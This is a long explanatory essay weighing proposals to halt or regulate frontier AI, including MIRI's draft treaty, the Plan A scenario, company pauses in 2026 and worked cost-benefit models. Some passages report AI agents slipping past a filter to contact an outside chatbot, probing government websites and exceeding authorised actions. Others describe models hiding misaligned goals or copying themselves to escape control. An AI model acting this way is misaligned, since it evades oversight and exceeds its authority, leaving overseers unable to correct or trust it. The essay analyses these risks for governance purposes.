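The draft treaty bans training a new model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or adding more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of training to an existing one. New runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP need written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, who first check that the code uses only approved techniques. Smaller runs need no permission.

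The treaty's main limit on training compute is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a thousandth of the example limit in *Keep the Future Human*. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, used about three times as much compute as the treaty would allow. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the compute used to train existing models because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it. Companies could keep running the models they already have.

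To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move it to a declared site within 120 days. Governments would look for undeclared chips using sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers. 16 H100s running at full speed would take about two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so a cluster small enough to stay undeclared is too slow to be much use for training a banned model from scratch.

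The rule is weaker for further training of existing models. The same 16 chips could reach that limit in ten weeks at full speed, or in six months at a more realistic 40% of that speed. A group that had downloaded a strong open-weight model could therefore break the treaty without owning enough hardware to have to declare it.

At declared sites, inspectors would use tamper-proof cameras, measure electricity and network traffic, and rerun some of the work to check that the operator had described it truthfully. They could also fit slow cables between the chips. Chips exchange much more data when training a model than when running a finished one, so slow cables can prevent training while customers continue to use finished models. Inspectors would have the chips switched off if they could not tell what the chips were doing.

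Limits on chips would not be enough, because each year engineers need only about a third as many operations as the year before to reach a given level of ability. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today would fit under the treaty's limit in a little over four years. The treaty would therefore also ban research into better AI chips and more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, though research on uses such as medical diagnosis could continue. Officials would interview researchers and track where those who used to do the banned work are employed. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 researchers, but concede that a few people with ordinary computers might find a different route to powerful AI.

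The United States and China would run the treaty together, and either could veto a decision by its technical staff. They would respond to violations first with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt a project that continued. The halt might end once researchers had a record of several years of solving problems in alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Leaders might also abandon it if they came to fear a secret project more than an open race.

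METR's finding that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration casts doubt on the draft's assumption that existing models cannot do much to advance AI research. That assumption was reasonable in August 2025, and it meant that inspectors had to watch only for new training. A halt that began now might also have to control what companies do with finished models. Scher and colleagues expect such controls to be more invasive, and warn that the monitoring could become impossible if governments wait too long.

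### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published its own international proposal, *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls this Plan A because it is a recommendation, whereas *AI 2027* was a forecast. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project believes that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

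In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo explains the plan's four principles. Governments would prevent automated research from causing an explosion in capabilities. Companies would publish everything that happened in the data centres they used for research, but keep their customers' conversations private. Other companies and countries would then catch up, which is meant to prevent a monopoly on AI. Governments would also make the growth in computing power reversible in case the deal collapsed.

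Under the plan's last and strangest principle, each side would give the other the means to destroy its newest data centres. After several years of slower progress, the world might have ten or a hundred times as much computing power as when the deal began, so a new race would be much faster than the one the deal had prevented. Each side could hand over a remote kill switch or build its data centres in a third country within the rival's reach. In the scenario, the United States builds in Mongolia and China builds in Canada.

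Plan A begins by pacing AI development and later includes a conditional pause. In the mid-2030s, countries stop at AI that matches top human experts and put very large numbers of these systems to work on alignment. The pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. MIRI wants to stop before AI can automate AI research, whereas Plan A would build such systems and rely on their help. Plan A's pause would also not feel like a halt to most people, since the scenario has economies growing by up to 100% a year and only 8% of Americans in paid jobs by 2037.

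The project thinks verification is feasible because about 99% of the relevant computing power is in data centres large enough to declare. Verification equipment would add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre. But Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that a country breaking the deal might need only days to succeed. With that much computing power and AI already as good as human experts, it could finish an intelligence explosion before its rivals noticed, or copy the AI's weights elsewhere just before those rivals destroyed its data centres.

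*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* defends letting computing power grow under an international deal, provided that countries prepare in advance to control it if the deal breaks down. The alternative is to dismantle chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to build the means to develop superintelligence. However, if no legal chips remained, a hidden stock of 100,000 could be decisive, although it would matter little if there were millions of legal ones.

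The authors put the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5–20%. Even if governments do, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He now thinks the United States should first regulate its own companies and then invite China to match those rules.

### What happened when companies paused

OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their work several times in 2026. The first pauses followed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI suspended some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. Axios reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, that this pause lasted two weeks and covered work meant to prepare the latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. OpenAI began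 to release GPT-6 Astra six days after that run resumed.

Anthropic announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations. For several weeks it had also paused its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise.

OpenAI's September pause was broader, covering training, evaluation and any use of tools by the company's most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributed it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around a filter and contacted an outside chatbot. AP instead linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards. Business Standard referred to the pause in the past tense after OpenAI's essay of 30 November, but did not say when it ended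 or what evidence had satisfied the company.

Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had also shelved plans to release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

| Company | What it stopped | When | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | August | After two weeks |
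| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | August | 28 August |
| Anthropic | Riskier training environments | Summer | After several weeks |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | September | When OpenAI was confident in its safeguards |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | None announced |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November | January at the earliest |

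These cases show that a company can stop dangerous work quickly when it wants to. They are poor evidence about a longer stop, because each company chose what to pause and when to resume, and its competitors kept working. A company would also lose staff and customers during a two-year pause, and a two-week pause reveals little about those losses.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary safety rules, once committed it to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change honestly reflected the company's incentives, but it removed the promise in a close race, when outsiders most need one. Transformer headlined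 its article "The end of voluntary pauses", but Anthropic still paused voluntarily twice later that year.

### Testing the argument for stopping

The case for stopping rests on four premises: methods for controlling AI are inadequate, failure would be irreversible, weaker measures will not work, and governments can enforce a stop. It also assumes that superintelligence could come fairly soon. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi says the loudest objection to the plan, and in some ways the best, is that superintelligence is far off. Someone who believes that has little reason to support a stop now, whatever they think of the four premises.

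OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, largely accepts the premise about control. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that he wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Developers build a model with an automated process that adjusts billions of numbers, rather than writing its goals by hand, and nobody can read the goals from those numbers. Kokotajlo adds that a capable model with the wrong goals might realise this and hide them until it no longer had to. Tests could then miss the most important failures.

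This evidence supports slowing down more clearly than stopping. Pachocki was writing about maximum speed, and some people hope that AI systems will do much of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that systems weak enough to be safe may not be able to solve the problem, and that stronger ones may not be trustworthy. Kokotajlo thinks a decade of human work alone would probably be too little, but that a huge workforce of honest AIs could plausibly finish the research in a few years. Both views are guesses, because nobody has built such systems.

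The premise about irreversible failure does not fit the accidents that have happened so far. OpenAI regained control of its agents, and Hugging Face survived. Scher and colleagues accept that humanity could probably survive misuse, mass unemployment and even wars caused by AI. They make an exception for a system capable enough to take power from people permanently. No experiment can safely confirm that such a failure would be final, and nobody knows how capable a system would have to be to cause one. People who think that level is close will want a low limit now, but those who think it is far off can oppose MIRI's treaty even if they agree with MIRI about superintelligence.

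MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) finds that every path except a halt carries an unacceptable risk. The history of company promises supports this for voluntary measures, but it can't show that binding measures would fail, because Congress has not tried them. MIRI's better argument is that regulators, like companies, do not know how to align superintelligence. But this argument, like Westover and Sheffield's objection to judging models one by one, is much weaker against a law that puts the burden of proof on the developer.

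Whether governments can enforce a stop depends on how precise it has to be. An inspector who knows nothing about AI can confirm that a data centre is using no electricity. It is harder to confirm that chips are serving customers and not training a new model, and harder still to confirm that a research team is not pursuing prohibited ideas. In the July letter, employees of frontier AI companies said that the world lacked the tools to deliberately control the pace of frontier development. MIRI accepts that inspectors would have to be on site until better technology exists. A government in a hurry could therefore enforce a crude and expensive stop sooner than a narrow one.

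### Rival countries and the US–China talks

Demis Hassabis refused to sign the 2023 letter because he expected only the signatories to stop. He asked who would have monitored a pause, and said the whole world would have to join, including China. Scher and colleagues largely agree. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. Their proposed treaty would therefore deny AI chips to countries that stayed outside it, giving them a reason to join.

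The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but not about stopping its development. At the end of April 2026, the Chinese scholars Xue Lan and Zeng Yi joined a discussion of AI risks that Senator Sanders held on Capitol Hill. The following week, the Wall Street Journal reported that Washington and Beijing were considering putting AI on the agenda of a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to Pekingnology.

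On 25 September, after another meeting between the presidents, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". In its statement, China called the latter the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* reported that the next exchange was due by November. On 26 September, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News.

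These steps are modest, but they resemble the start of MIRI's timetable, in which countries build confidence and share information before they accept limits. An incident channel could also help if an AI agent from one country broke into computers in the other, because the victim might otherwise mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack. The channel does not let either side check how the other trains its models.

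### What builds up during a pause

Hassabis also objected that chips and data centres would keep improving during a long moratorium on AI research, so that when it ended, a gifted teenager might have the power of a data centre at home. Researchers call this build-up a hardware overhang, and better algorithms would add to it.

If the computing power available for the largest training runs kept growing about 4.5-fold a year during a two-year ban on training, and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a company could afterwards use about 20 times as much computing power nine times as efficiently. Its effective computing power would then jump about 180-fold in a single step. That estimate is probably too high, because investors would pay for fewer chips if nobody could train new models on them, though companies would still buy some to serve customers.

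Without the ban, the same 180-fold growth would have happened over the same two years, so a pause doesn't make AI more powerful on any date than it would otherwise have been. But it does eliminate the intermediate models, whose failures could have taught developers and the public something before the big step. How much that loss matters depends on how well researchers used the two years and whether they needed those models to make progress on safety.

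MIRI would prevent most of the build-up by banning research on algorithms and, if necessary, limiting chip production. *Keep the Future Human* would let an international agency lower the training limit as algorithms improved. Governments could also end a pause gradually, raising the limit a few-fold at a time and testing the models at each step. These measures all depend on somebody still being able to enforce the rules when the pause ends. If the agreement collapses, developers can take the whole jump at once. Plan A's kill switches are meant to reduce this danger.

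### Lost benefits and the charge of surveillance

On 18 November 2026 Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause at the New York Times' DealBook Summit. He had favoured narrow technical rules, but said companies had blocked them for years. *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the pause would cover only the biggest training runs. Companies could still sell access to their existing models and build narrow ones, such as voice models or AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Meanwhile they could make their models more secure and help repair critical infrastructure.

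These exceptions would preserve many of the benefits. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI stayed at its present level, it would change the world over 20 years about as much as the internet did. Hendrycks said that frontier companies other than Google have few people working on health care, and that some have one or none, because their revenue comes from coding. This weakens the claim that a pause would interrupt urgent work on curing disease. But scientists elsewhere use general-purpose models, and a better model might speed up their work. Exceptions for narrow models also could not make up for the delay for anyone who shares Bostrom's hope that superintelligence would cure ageing.

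Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink and now runs Science Corporation, replied on the same panel that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

How far he is right depends on how long the pause lasts and whether research continues. A training run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, somewhat smaller than the largest of 2026, would take 80 years on 1,000 H100 chips running at 40% of full speed. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, the same chips could train an equally capable model in one year by about the end of 2030. A thousand H100s cost roughly $30 million at 2025 prices, which a great many companies and universities could afford. Inspectors could start with a few very large data centres, but within four years they would have to watch thousands of smaller ones.

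MIRI would slow this spread by restricting research, but that would require monitoring people as well as machines. Its treaty would forbid anyone to teach or publish the banned methods. The American government has long treated some nuclear research as secret from the moment of discovery, even when a private citizen does the research, and the courts have never settled whether the Constitution allows this.

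Scher and colleagues answer that the present course threatens freedom more, because the first company to control a superintelligence could leave between one and ten people with unrivalled power. They also point out that two federal inspectors are stationed at every commercial nuclear plant in the United States, and few people would call that a surveillance state. This comparison supports inspecting data centres, but not a rule that lets officials question mathematicians about their ideas. A pause of two or three years on the largest training runs could work without such a rule, so Hodak's charge is much stronger against MIRI's treaty than against the early years of the pause that Hendrycks described.

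### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Scientists have stopped promising research before. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other biologists published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining genetic material from different organisms. The first kind would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would have joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The biologists feared that altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory and spread disease.

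No law backed the request, but biologists generally respected it. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with precautions that became stricter as the risk of an experiment rose, including more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They still ruled out a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous organisms. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in June 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as the danger turned out to be smaller than many had feared.

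Scher and colleagues cite Asilomar as evidence that scientists will sometimes agree to restrict their own work. The moratorium that preceded the conference was also well designed. It covered a few specific experiments, and the scientists who proposed it had asked for an international meeting early the next year to decide what should follow. The 2023 letter on AI set a minimum length for a pause but included no plan for deciding what should follow it.

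The biologists had an easier problem, though. They could postpone a few experiments and carry on with the rest of their research, whereas a pause on frontier training would stop the main work of companies worth about a trillion dollars each. No biotechnology industry of any size existed to object, and Genentech, one of its first companies, was not founded until 1976. Governments paid for much of the research and could withdraw grants from anyone who broke the guidelines. The biologists also had a practical way to resume, because they knew how to build sealed laboratories and bacteria do not plan an escape, as a superintelligence might. Nobody can yet say what the equivalent precautions for superintelligence would be.

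The moratorium also had no means of detecting a government that cheated. In the 1970s the Soviet Union started a secret programme that used genetic engineering to develop biological weapons, even though it had signed a treaty banning them. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. A secret project to train a frontier model would be harder to hide, because it would need many thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, but detecting it would still require monitoring.

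## How the best response depends on what one assumes

People who agree about everything that has happened so far may still disagree about whether to halt AI or only pass a reporting law. They usually differ on four assumptions: how much time is left, how hard it is to make powerful AI safe, whether rival countries will cooperate, and how large and permanent the harm could be. Two published comparisons use assumptions like these to choose among strategies, but both leave out something that could change the result.

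### Three strategies and a reader's objection

Martin and colleagues compared three strategies in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (2024). Under cooperative development, many companies and countries keep building AI under some regulation and try to deploy defences, such as better cybersecurity, before dangerous systems spread. Under strategic advantage, one country or a small alliance puts AI development under government control, tries to hold back its rivals and aims to build powerful AI first. A global moratorium halts all development above set limits.

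The ranking of responses depends on how hard alignment is and how long there is to solve it. Martin and colleagues grade the difficulty from 1 to 10. At levels 1 to 3, today's training methods are enough. At levels 4 to 7, methods that are still experimental would work, such as probes that read a model's internal states. At levels 8 to 10, developers need fundamentally new methods or cannot succeed at all. They count a timeline as short if it is under 5 years and long if it is over 20.

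On long enough timelines, cooperative development is best however hard alignment is, because researchers might find a safer kind of AI and countries might learn to work together. Strategic advantage becomes a stronger option when timelines are shorter and alignment is easy or moderately hard. A moratorium is best when alignment is very hard and timelines aren't long, since nobody benefits from winning a race if every competitor's system would turn against its maker. Martin and colleagues also lean towards a moratorium on extremely short timelines, even if alignment is easy, because the world would have too little time to prepare for weapons that AI might help people invent.

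This makes a moratorium most attractive when there is least time to arrange one. Martin and colleagues consider it the hardest of the three strategies to bring about, and accept that countries would need time to agree on it. Their ranking leaves out this difficulty because it assumes that all three strategies are feasible and that the reader starts with no preference among them. It is therefore more useful to a government for judging which strategy would be best if achieved than for deciding which to attempt.

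The ranking also assumes that the difficulty of alignment is known. A reader objected that even a modest chance that alignment is hard favours a moratorium, because losing control of AI would be much worse than delaying it. The reader made an exception for anyone who thinks a moratorium might permanently prevent safe AI. Martin's team agreed that uncertainty would probably strengthen the case for a moratorium, but replied that a failed one could be as disastrous as misalignment. It might slow the most careful developers most, and they would lose the lead they needed to build defences. Both points are sound, but weighing them requires probabilities that neither side gave.

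### MIRI's four futures

MIRI's technical governance team described four futures in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* and rated each for four dangers. One danger is lock-in, where the world gets stuck with harmful values or a lasting authoritarian regime.

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
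| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

An off switch is the technical, legal and institutional means of shutting down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world, built before anyone decides to use it. In the national project, the American government races to superintelligence and tries to control AI development everywhere. Under a light touch, governments leave most decisions to AI companies. The threat of sabotage closely resembles the deterrence plan in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

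MIRI's *Summary* of April 2026 calls a global halt the only sufficient response, and says that governments should start with the off switch if a halt is not yet politically feasible. MIRI expects the off switch to appeal to people who doubt that alignment is hard, because the monitoring it involves would also help against terrorism and other security threats.

In the table, the halt does at least as well as every alternative in every column. No way of weighing the four dangers would rank an alternative higher, so any reason to prefer one has to come from something the columns leave out. MIRI lists drawbacks of a halt, including that it would be difficult to implement and would delay the benefits of AI, but these do not affect the ratings. The ratings also assume that the halt works. If one large country secretly ignored it, the danger of losing control would no longer be low.

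More seriously, the table omits strict national regulation. Amodei's plan, which includes compulsory testing and a power to block training, is neither a light touch nor a government race to superintelligence. The table therefore cannot show that a halt is better than binding regulation, the comparison that matters most to many legislators.

MIRI lists the assumptions its predictions and plans depend on. It assumes that alignment is hard, that defences will often fail against weapons developed with AI, and that countries can agree on a halt and enforce it. It also assumes that nobody wins a race to superintelligence, because either a Chinese or an American system would probably be misaligned and cause human extinction.

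Dodge and Hochberg (2026), who oppose a treaty in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, start instead from AI's potential to greatly increase a state's power, which they give as the reason the United States and China are investing so much in it. If an AI does what its owner wants, a country that gives up the race may lose badly, but if it doesn't, winning is worth nothing. Much of the dispute over China is therefore about how hard alignment is, even when nobody mentions it.

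A government could try to race first and stop if alignment proved too hard. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which considers how the United States might run a national project, advises the project to keep assessing whether it is on track to control systems more intelligent than people, and to stay able to change course. That is sensible advice for any such project, but racing would make a later halt more difficult, because rivals would have had years to build their own projects and would have little reason to trust the country that started the race. MIRI also thinks a halt would carry a greater risk of authoritarian lock-in if one country had already gained a decisive advantage.

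### A worked example

A small calculation shows when the reader's objection to Martin and colleagues succeeds. Suppose that without restrictions the chance of catastrophe is 50% if safety is hard and 2% if it is easy. Regulation halves the risk and causes a loss of 2. A stop that holds removes 90% of the risk and causes a loss of 15, mostly in forgone benefits. These numbers are invented. The table adds the loss from each response to the remaining expected loss from catastrophe, for catastrophes with a loss of 100 and of 1,000.

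| Cost of a catastrophe | Chance that safety is hard | No restrictions | Regulation | A stop that holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 2 | 3 | 15.2 |
| 100 | 10% | 6.8 | 5.4 | 15.7 |
| 100 | 50% | 26 | 15 | 17.6 |
| 100 | 100% | 50 | 27 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 20 | 12 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 68 | 36 | 21.8 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 260 | 132 | 41 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 500 | 252 | 65 |

If *h* is the chance that safety is hard, the risk without restrictions is *R* = 0.02 + 0.48*h*. A stop removes 40 percentage points more of that risk than regulation does and costs 13 more, so with a catastrophe that costs *D* it is the better choice when

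0.4*RD* > 13

If the loss from a catastrophe is set at 100, stopping is best when the chance that safety is hard exceeds about 64%. Regulation is best between about 4% and 64%, and doing nothing is best below 4%. If the loss is set at 1,000, stopping is best above about 3%.

The reader's objection therefore holds only for the larger catastrophe. The lower value might suit a terrible disaster from which the world recovers, and the higher value might suit something closer to extinction. Two people who put the chance that safety is hard at 30% would disagree about stopping if only one thought the harm would be permanent.

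A stop may fail, leaving the full risk in place while still incurring the cost of stopping. If safety is hard and a catastrophe costs 1,000, a stop that fails with probability *f* costs 65 + 450*f*, compared with 252 for regulation. Stopping is still better if the chance of failure is below about 42%. If there is only a 10% chance that safety is hard, this threshold falls to 23%.

The 42% limit on a stop's failure rate hardly rises if the catastrophe is assumed to be worse. Even if the harm were set at a billion, a stop that failed more than 44% of the time would be worse than regulation, because on average it would remove less than half the risk. People who want to stop AI therefore have to show that a stop would probably hold, as well as that the harm would be large. If a failed stop made things worse, as Martin's team fears, the stop would have to be even more reliable. For example, if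 failure raised the risk from 50% to 60%, the limit would drop from 42% to 34%.

The result depends just as much on how well regulation works. In the example, regulation halves the risk even when safety is hard, but MIRI would expect a much smaller reduction, because regulators do not know how to align superintelligence either. If regulation removed only a tenth of the risk, stopping would be better unless it failed more than 86% of the time. If strict regulation removed four-fifths of the risk, stopping would be better only if it failed no more than about 8% of the time. Two people who agree on the danger will therefore reach opposite conclusions if one trusts a rule that puts the burden of proof on developers and the other expects companies to evade it.

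A regulation or treaty can reduce a danger only if it is in force before the danger arrives. Short timelines therefore favour whichever response can be ready first, and are not in themselves a reason to stop advanced AI instead of regulating it.

### Containment as a way to make a stop hold

In this example, containment matters mainly because it makes a stop less likely to fail. Suppose a stop has a 50% chance of failing because people can smuggle chips and steal models. If safety is hard and a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1,000, the stop has an expected loss of 290, more than regulation. If tracking chips and guarding model weights add 3 to the loss but cut the chance of failure to 20%, the total falls to 158, which makes stopping much better than regulation.

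It is doubtful that containment can do this for long. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that the gap with China narrowed despite three years of tightening chip controls. On OpenRouter, a service that directs users' requests to different models, Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. Those figures reflect price as well as ability, so they are weak evidence of who leads at the frontier, but they show that the controls have not kept Chinese developers out of the market. Just Security takes Suleyman's more modest view that chip controls gain time, and would use that time to write the regulation that the United States lacks. A head start of a year might be enough for that, but a stop needs containment to work for as long as the stop lasts.

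A group of more than two dozen researchers wants to use hardware to enforce a halt in frontier AI training. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explain the idea in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. For perhaps ten years, manufacturers would replace chips that can train frontier models with inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but restrict the operations that training requires. Inspectors would then have less need to check what each new chip was doing, though they would still have to watch the training chips already in data centres. The plan would fail if a country with its own chip factories refused to take part.

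### How long an agreement could last

Rivals' willingness to cooperate may also change during a pause. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Each country is better off if both pause, but each could gain by secretly continuing. Monitoring can deter this if it detects cheating early enough for the other country to respond. The agreement is worth keeping only while monitoring costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

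Computing power keeps growing during the pause, doubling every six months in Gan's example. If the follower cheated when the pause began, it would need 12 months to catch the leader. If it cheated two years later, it would need less than six, even though neither country's models had improved. The other side therefore has less and less time to respond, and deterring cheating takes more and more monitoring. In the example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months.

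| Change to Gan's example | How long cooperation remains worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both countries do verified safety research during the pause | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |

These dates are illustrative because they depend on assumed national payoffs that nobody has measured. The model also leaves out the security risk of letting a rival's inspectors into sensitive sites, which would shorten the agreement further. But the mechanism does not depend on the exact figures, and it is a problem for Plan A, which lets computing power grow and includes a five-year pause. MIRI's treaty would slow this process if it limited chip production.

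Both calculations suggest that cheap verification does more to support a stop than another warning about how bad a catastrophe would be. The model also supports acting early, because an agreement gets harder to keep as computing power grows.

Regulation at home can backfire too if the follower keeps racing. Gan finds that a monthly cap on risk, or a rule that companies use only older models for AI research, lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raises the chance that someone does. Both rules cause most of their delay late in development, when the follower can catch up at a high and dangerous level of ability. Reserving fixed shares of computing power for customers and safety research spreads the delay more evenly. Gan's finding counts against the risk cap that AI Futures Project considers ideal, at least for a country acting alone.

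### How hard safety is, in months

Calling AI safety "hard" or "easy" doesn't specify how much time the research would need. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can promise both to keep the monthly risk under a ceiling and to delay AI by no more than a year, so that a rival cannot catch up. In the paper's example, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling without safety research, so the research has to halve the risk almost six times. That would take at least 17.2 months, even if a company devoted all its computing power to safety.

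In Gan's model, development takes 18 months at full speed and up to 30 with the permitted delay. If safety research were only half as productive as the example assumes, it would take more than 34 months, and no rule could meet both the safety requirement and the limit on delay. Meeting both is possible only if productivity is at least 57% of the assumed figure.

In the best case, a company could spend the first months on safety alone and then repeat its normal development with a smaller share of its computing power, because its total would have grown by then. At the lowest productivity for which Gan shows this works, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. The 75% and several other inputs come from the AI Futures Project's illustration, so the example can show how the promises conflict but not how dangerous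 AI is.

Nobody knows how productive safety research is, and a pause might change its productivity. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists, as one argument for racing, that progress in alignment may come mostly from progress in frontier AI, much as Bostrom expects. If so, a stop would slow the safety research it is meant to make time for. Scher and colleagues worry instead that a pause could be too short. They think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

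A stop has to last longer than the safety research takes. Under Gan's assumptions about rivals, an agreement holds for about one and a half to three years. If the research takes a decade, the agreement will collapse before the problem is solved, with far more computing power available than when it began. Someone who thinks safety is very hard has a strong reason to want a stop, but needs it to last much longer than a moderate pessimist would.

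### When the chance to stop disappears

Many people would like to regulate now and stop later if the evidence gets worse. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett examines what could make that impossible. Barnett works at MIRI, where he co-wrote its comparison of four futures, and he presented the paper at a workshop of ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

He starts from a halt like the one in MIRI's treaty and lists 15 developments that could defeat it. He considers five of them almost impossible to reverse, six difficult to reverse and four reversible.

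| What could go wrong | Examples | How hard it would be to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Governments lose track of chips | Smuggling, hidden stockpiles, more countries able to make chips | Difficult |
| Limits on training stop working | Training spread over many small sites | Difficult |
| | More efficient algorithms, new kinds of AI | Almost impossible |
| Someone builds a dangerous model | Stolen or published weights, AI that copies itself to new computers | Almost impossible |
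| Politics turns against a stop | Dependence on AI, a world with more competing powers | Difficult |
| | Lobbying by AI companies, refusal to accept inspectors | Reversible |

A dangerous model is much harder to contain than to prevent. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run it afterwards. Deleting the model would not reassure a rival, because training leaves many copies on different machines and nobody knows how to prove that every copy has been deleted. Once such a model exists, governments would have to monitor small clusters as well as large data centres.

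Better algorithms could make the limits useless without any dramatic event. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today would fit under MIRI's limit in about four years at the low end of that range, and in less than 14 months at the high end.

Barnett also counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help people build a harmful one. Given METR's November findings about Anthropic, an existing model may already fit that description, so part of the window could have closed. His definition is broad, though, and can include a model that makes researchers much faster but can't produce a dangerous successor without them.

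Political support for restricting AI can change quickly in either direction. Barnett expects AI companies to gain influence and lobby against restrictions. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November, the largest stock market listing in history. Many more people now own shares whose value depends partly on continued AI progress. Yet 11 days after the listing, Anthropic's chief executive asked for legal limits on that progress, so companies with a commercial interest in AI do not always simply oppose restrictions.

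The worked example can show how the risk of losing the ability to stop affects a plan to regulate first. Suppose a government regulates now and will learn, before the danger arrives, whether safety is hard. If it is, stopping then costs another 15. When a catastrophe costs 1,000 and there is a 10% chance that safety is hard, this plan costs 17.5, compared with 21.8 for stopping at once. It still costs less if the chance of losing the ability to stop is below about 23%. If the chance that safety is hard is 50%, that threshold falls below 2%.

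In this example, people who think safety is probably easy should favour regulating first, and people who think it has an even chance of being hard should favour stopping now. This result assumes that an immediate stop would hold, which is doubtful today because there are hardly any ways to verify one. It also assumes that the government learns in time whether safety is hard. If the government could lift an immediate stop once safety proved easy, the downside of stopping would be smaller than the example suggests.

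Barnett thinks nobody can see a point of no return in advance, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell what a model will be able to do until developers have trained it. He therefore wants governments to act early but does not propose a halt now. He recommends tracking chips, keeping the chip industry concentrated in a few places, developing ways to monitor chips, following what models can do, and talking to China.

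These measures would make a later stop more likely to work. He calls their cost relatively small, but it would not be small for universities and start-ups. To keep chips in a few large data centres, he would limit direct sales to small buyers and have them rent computing power instead, making them more dependent on the largest cloud companies, some of which also build frontier models. If the point of no return really is invisible, these measures could also come too late.

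### Measures that several camps can support

Most of what Barnett recommends would also be useful to people who hope never to see a halt.

| Measure | Why someone who wants a halt would support it | Why someone who opposes a halt might support it | Where they would disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
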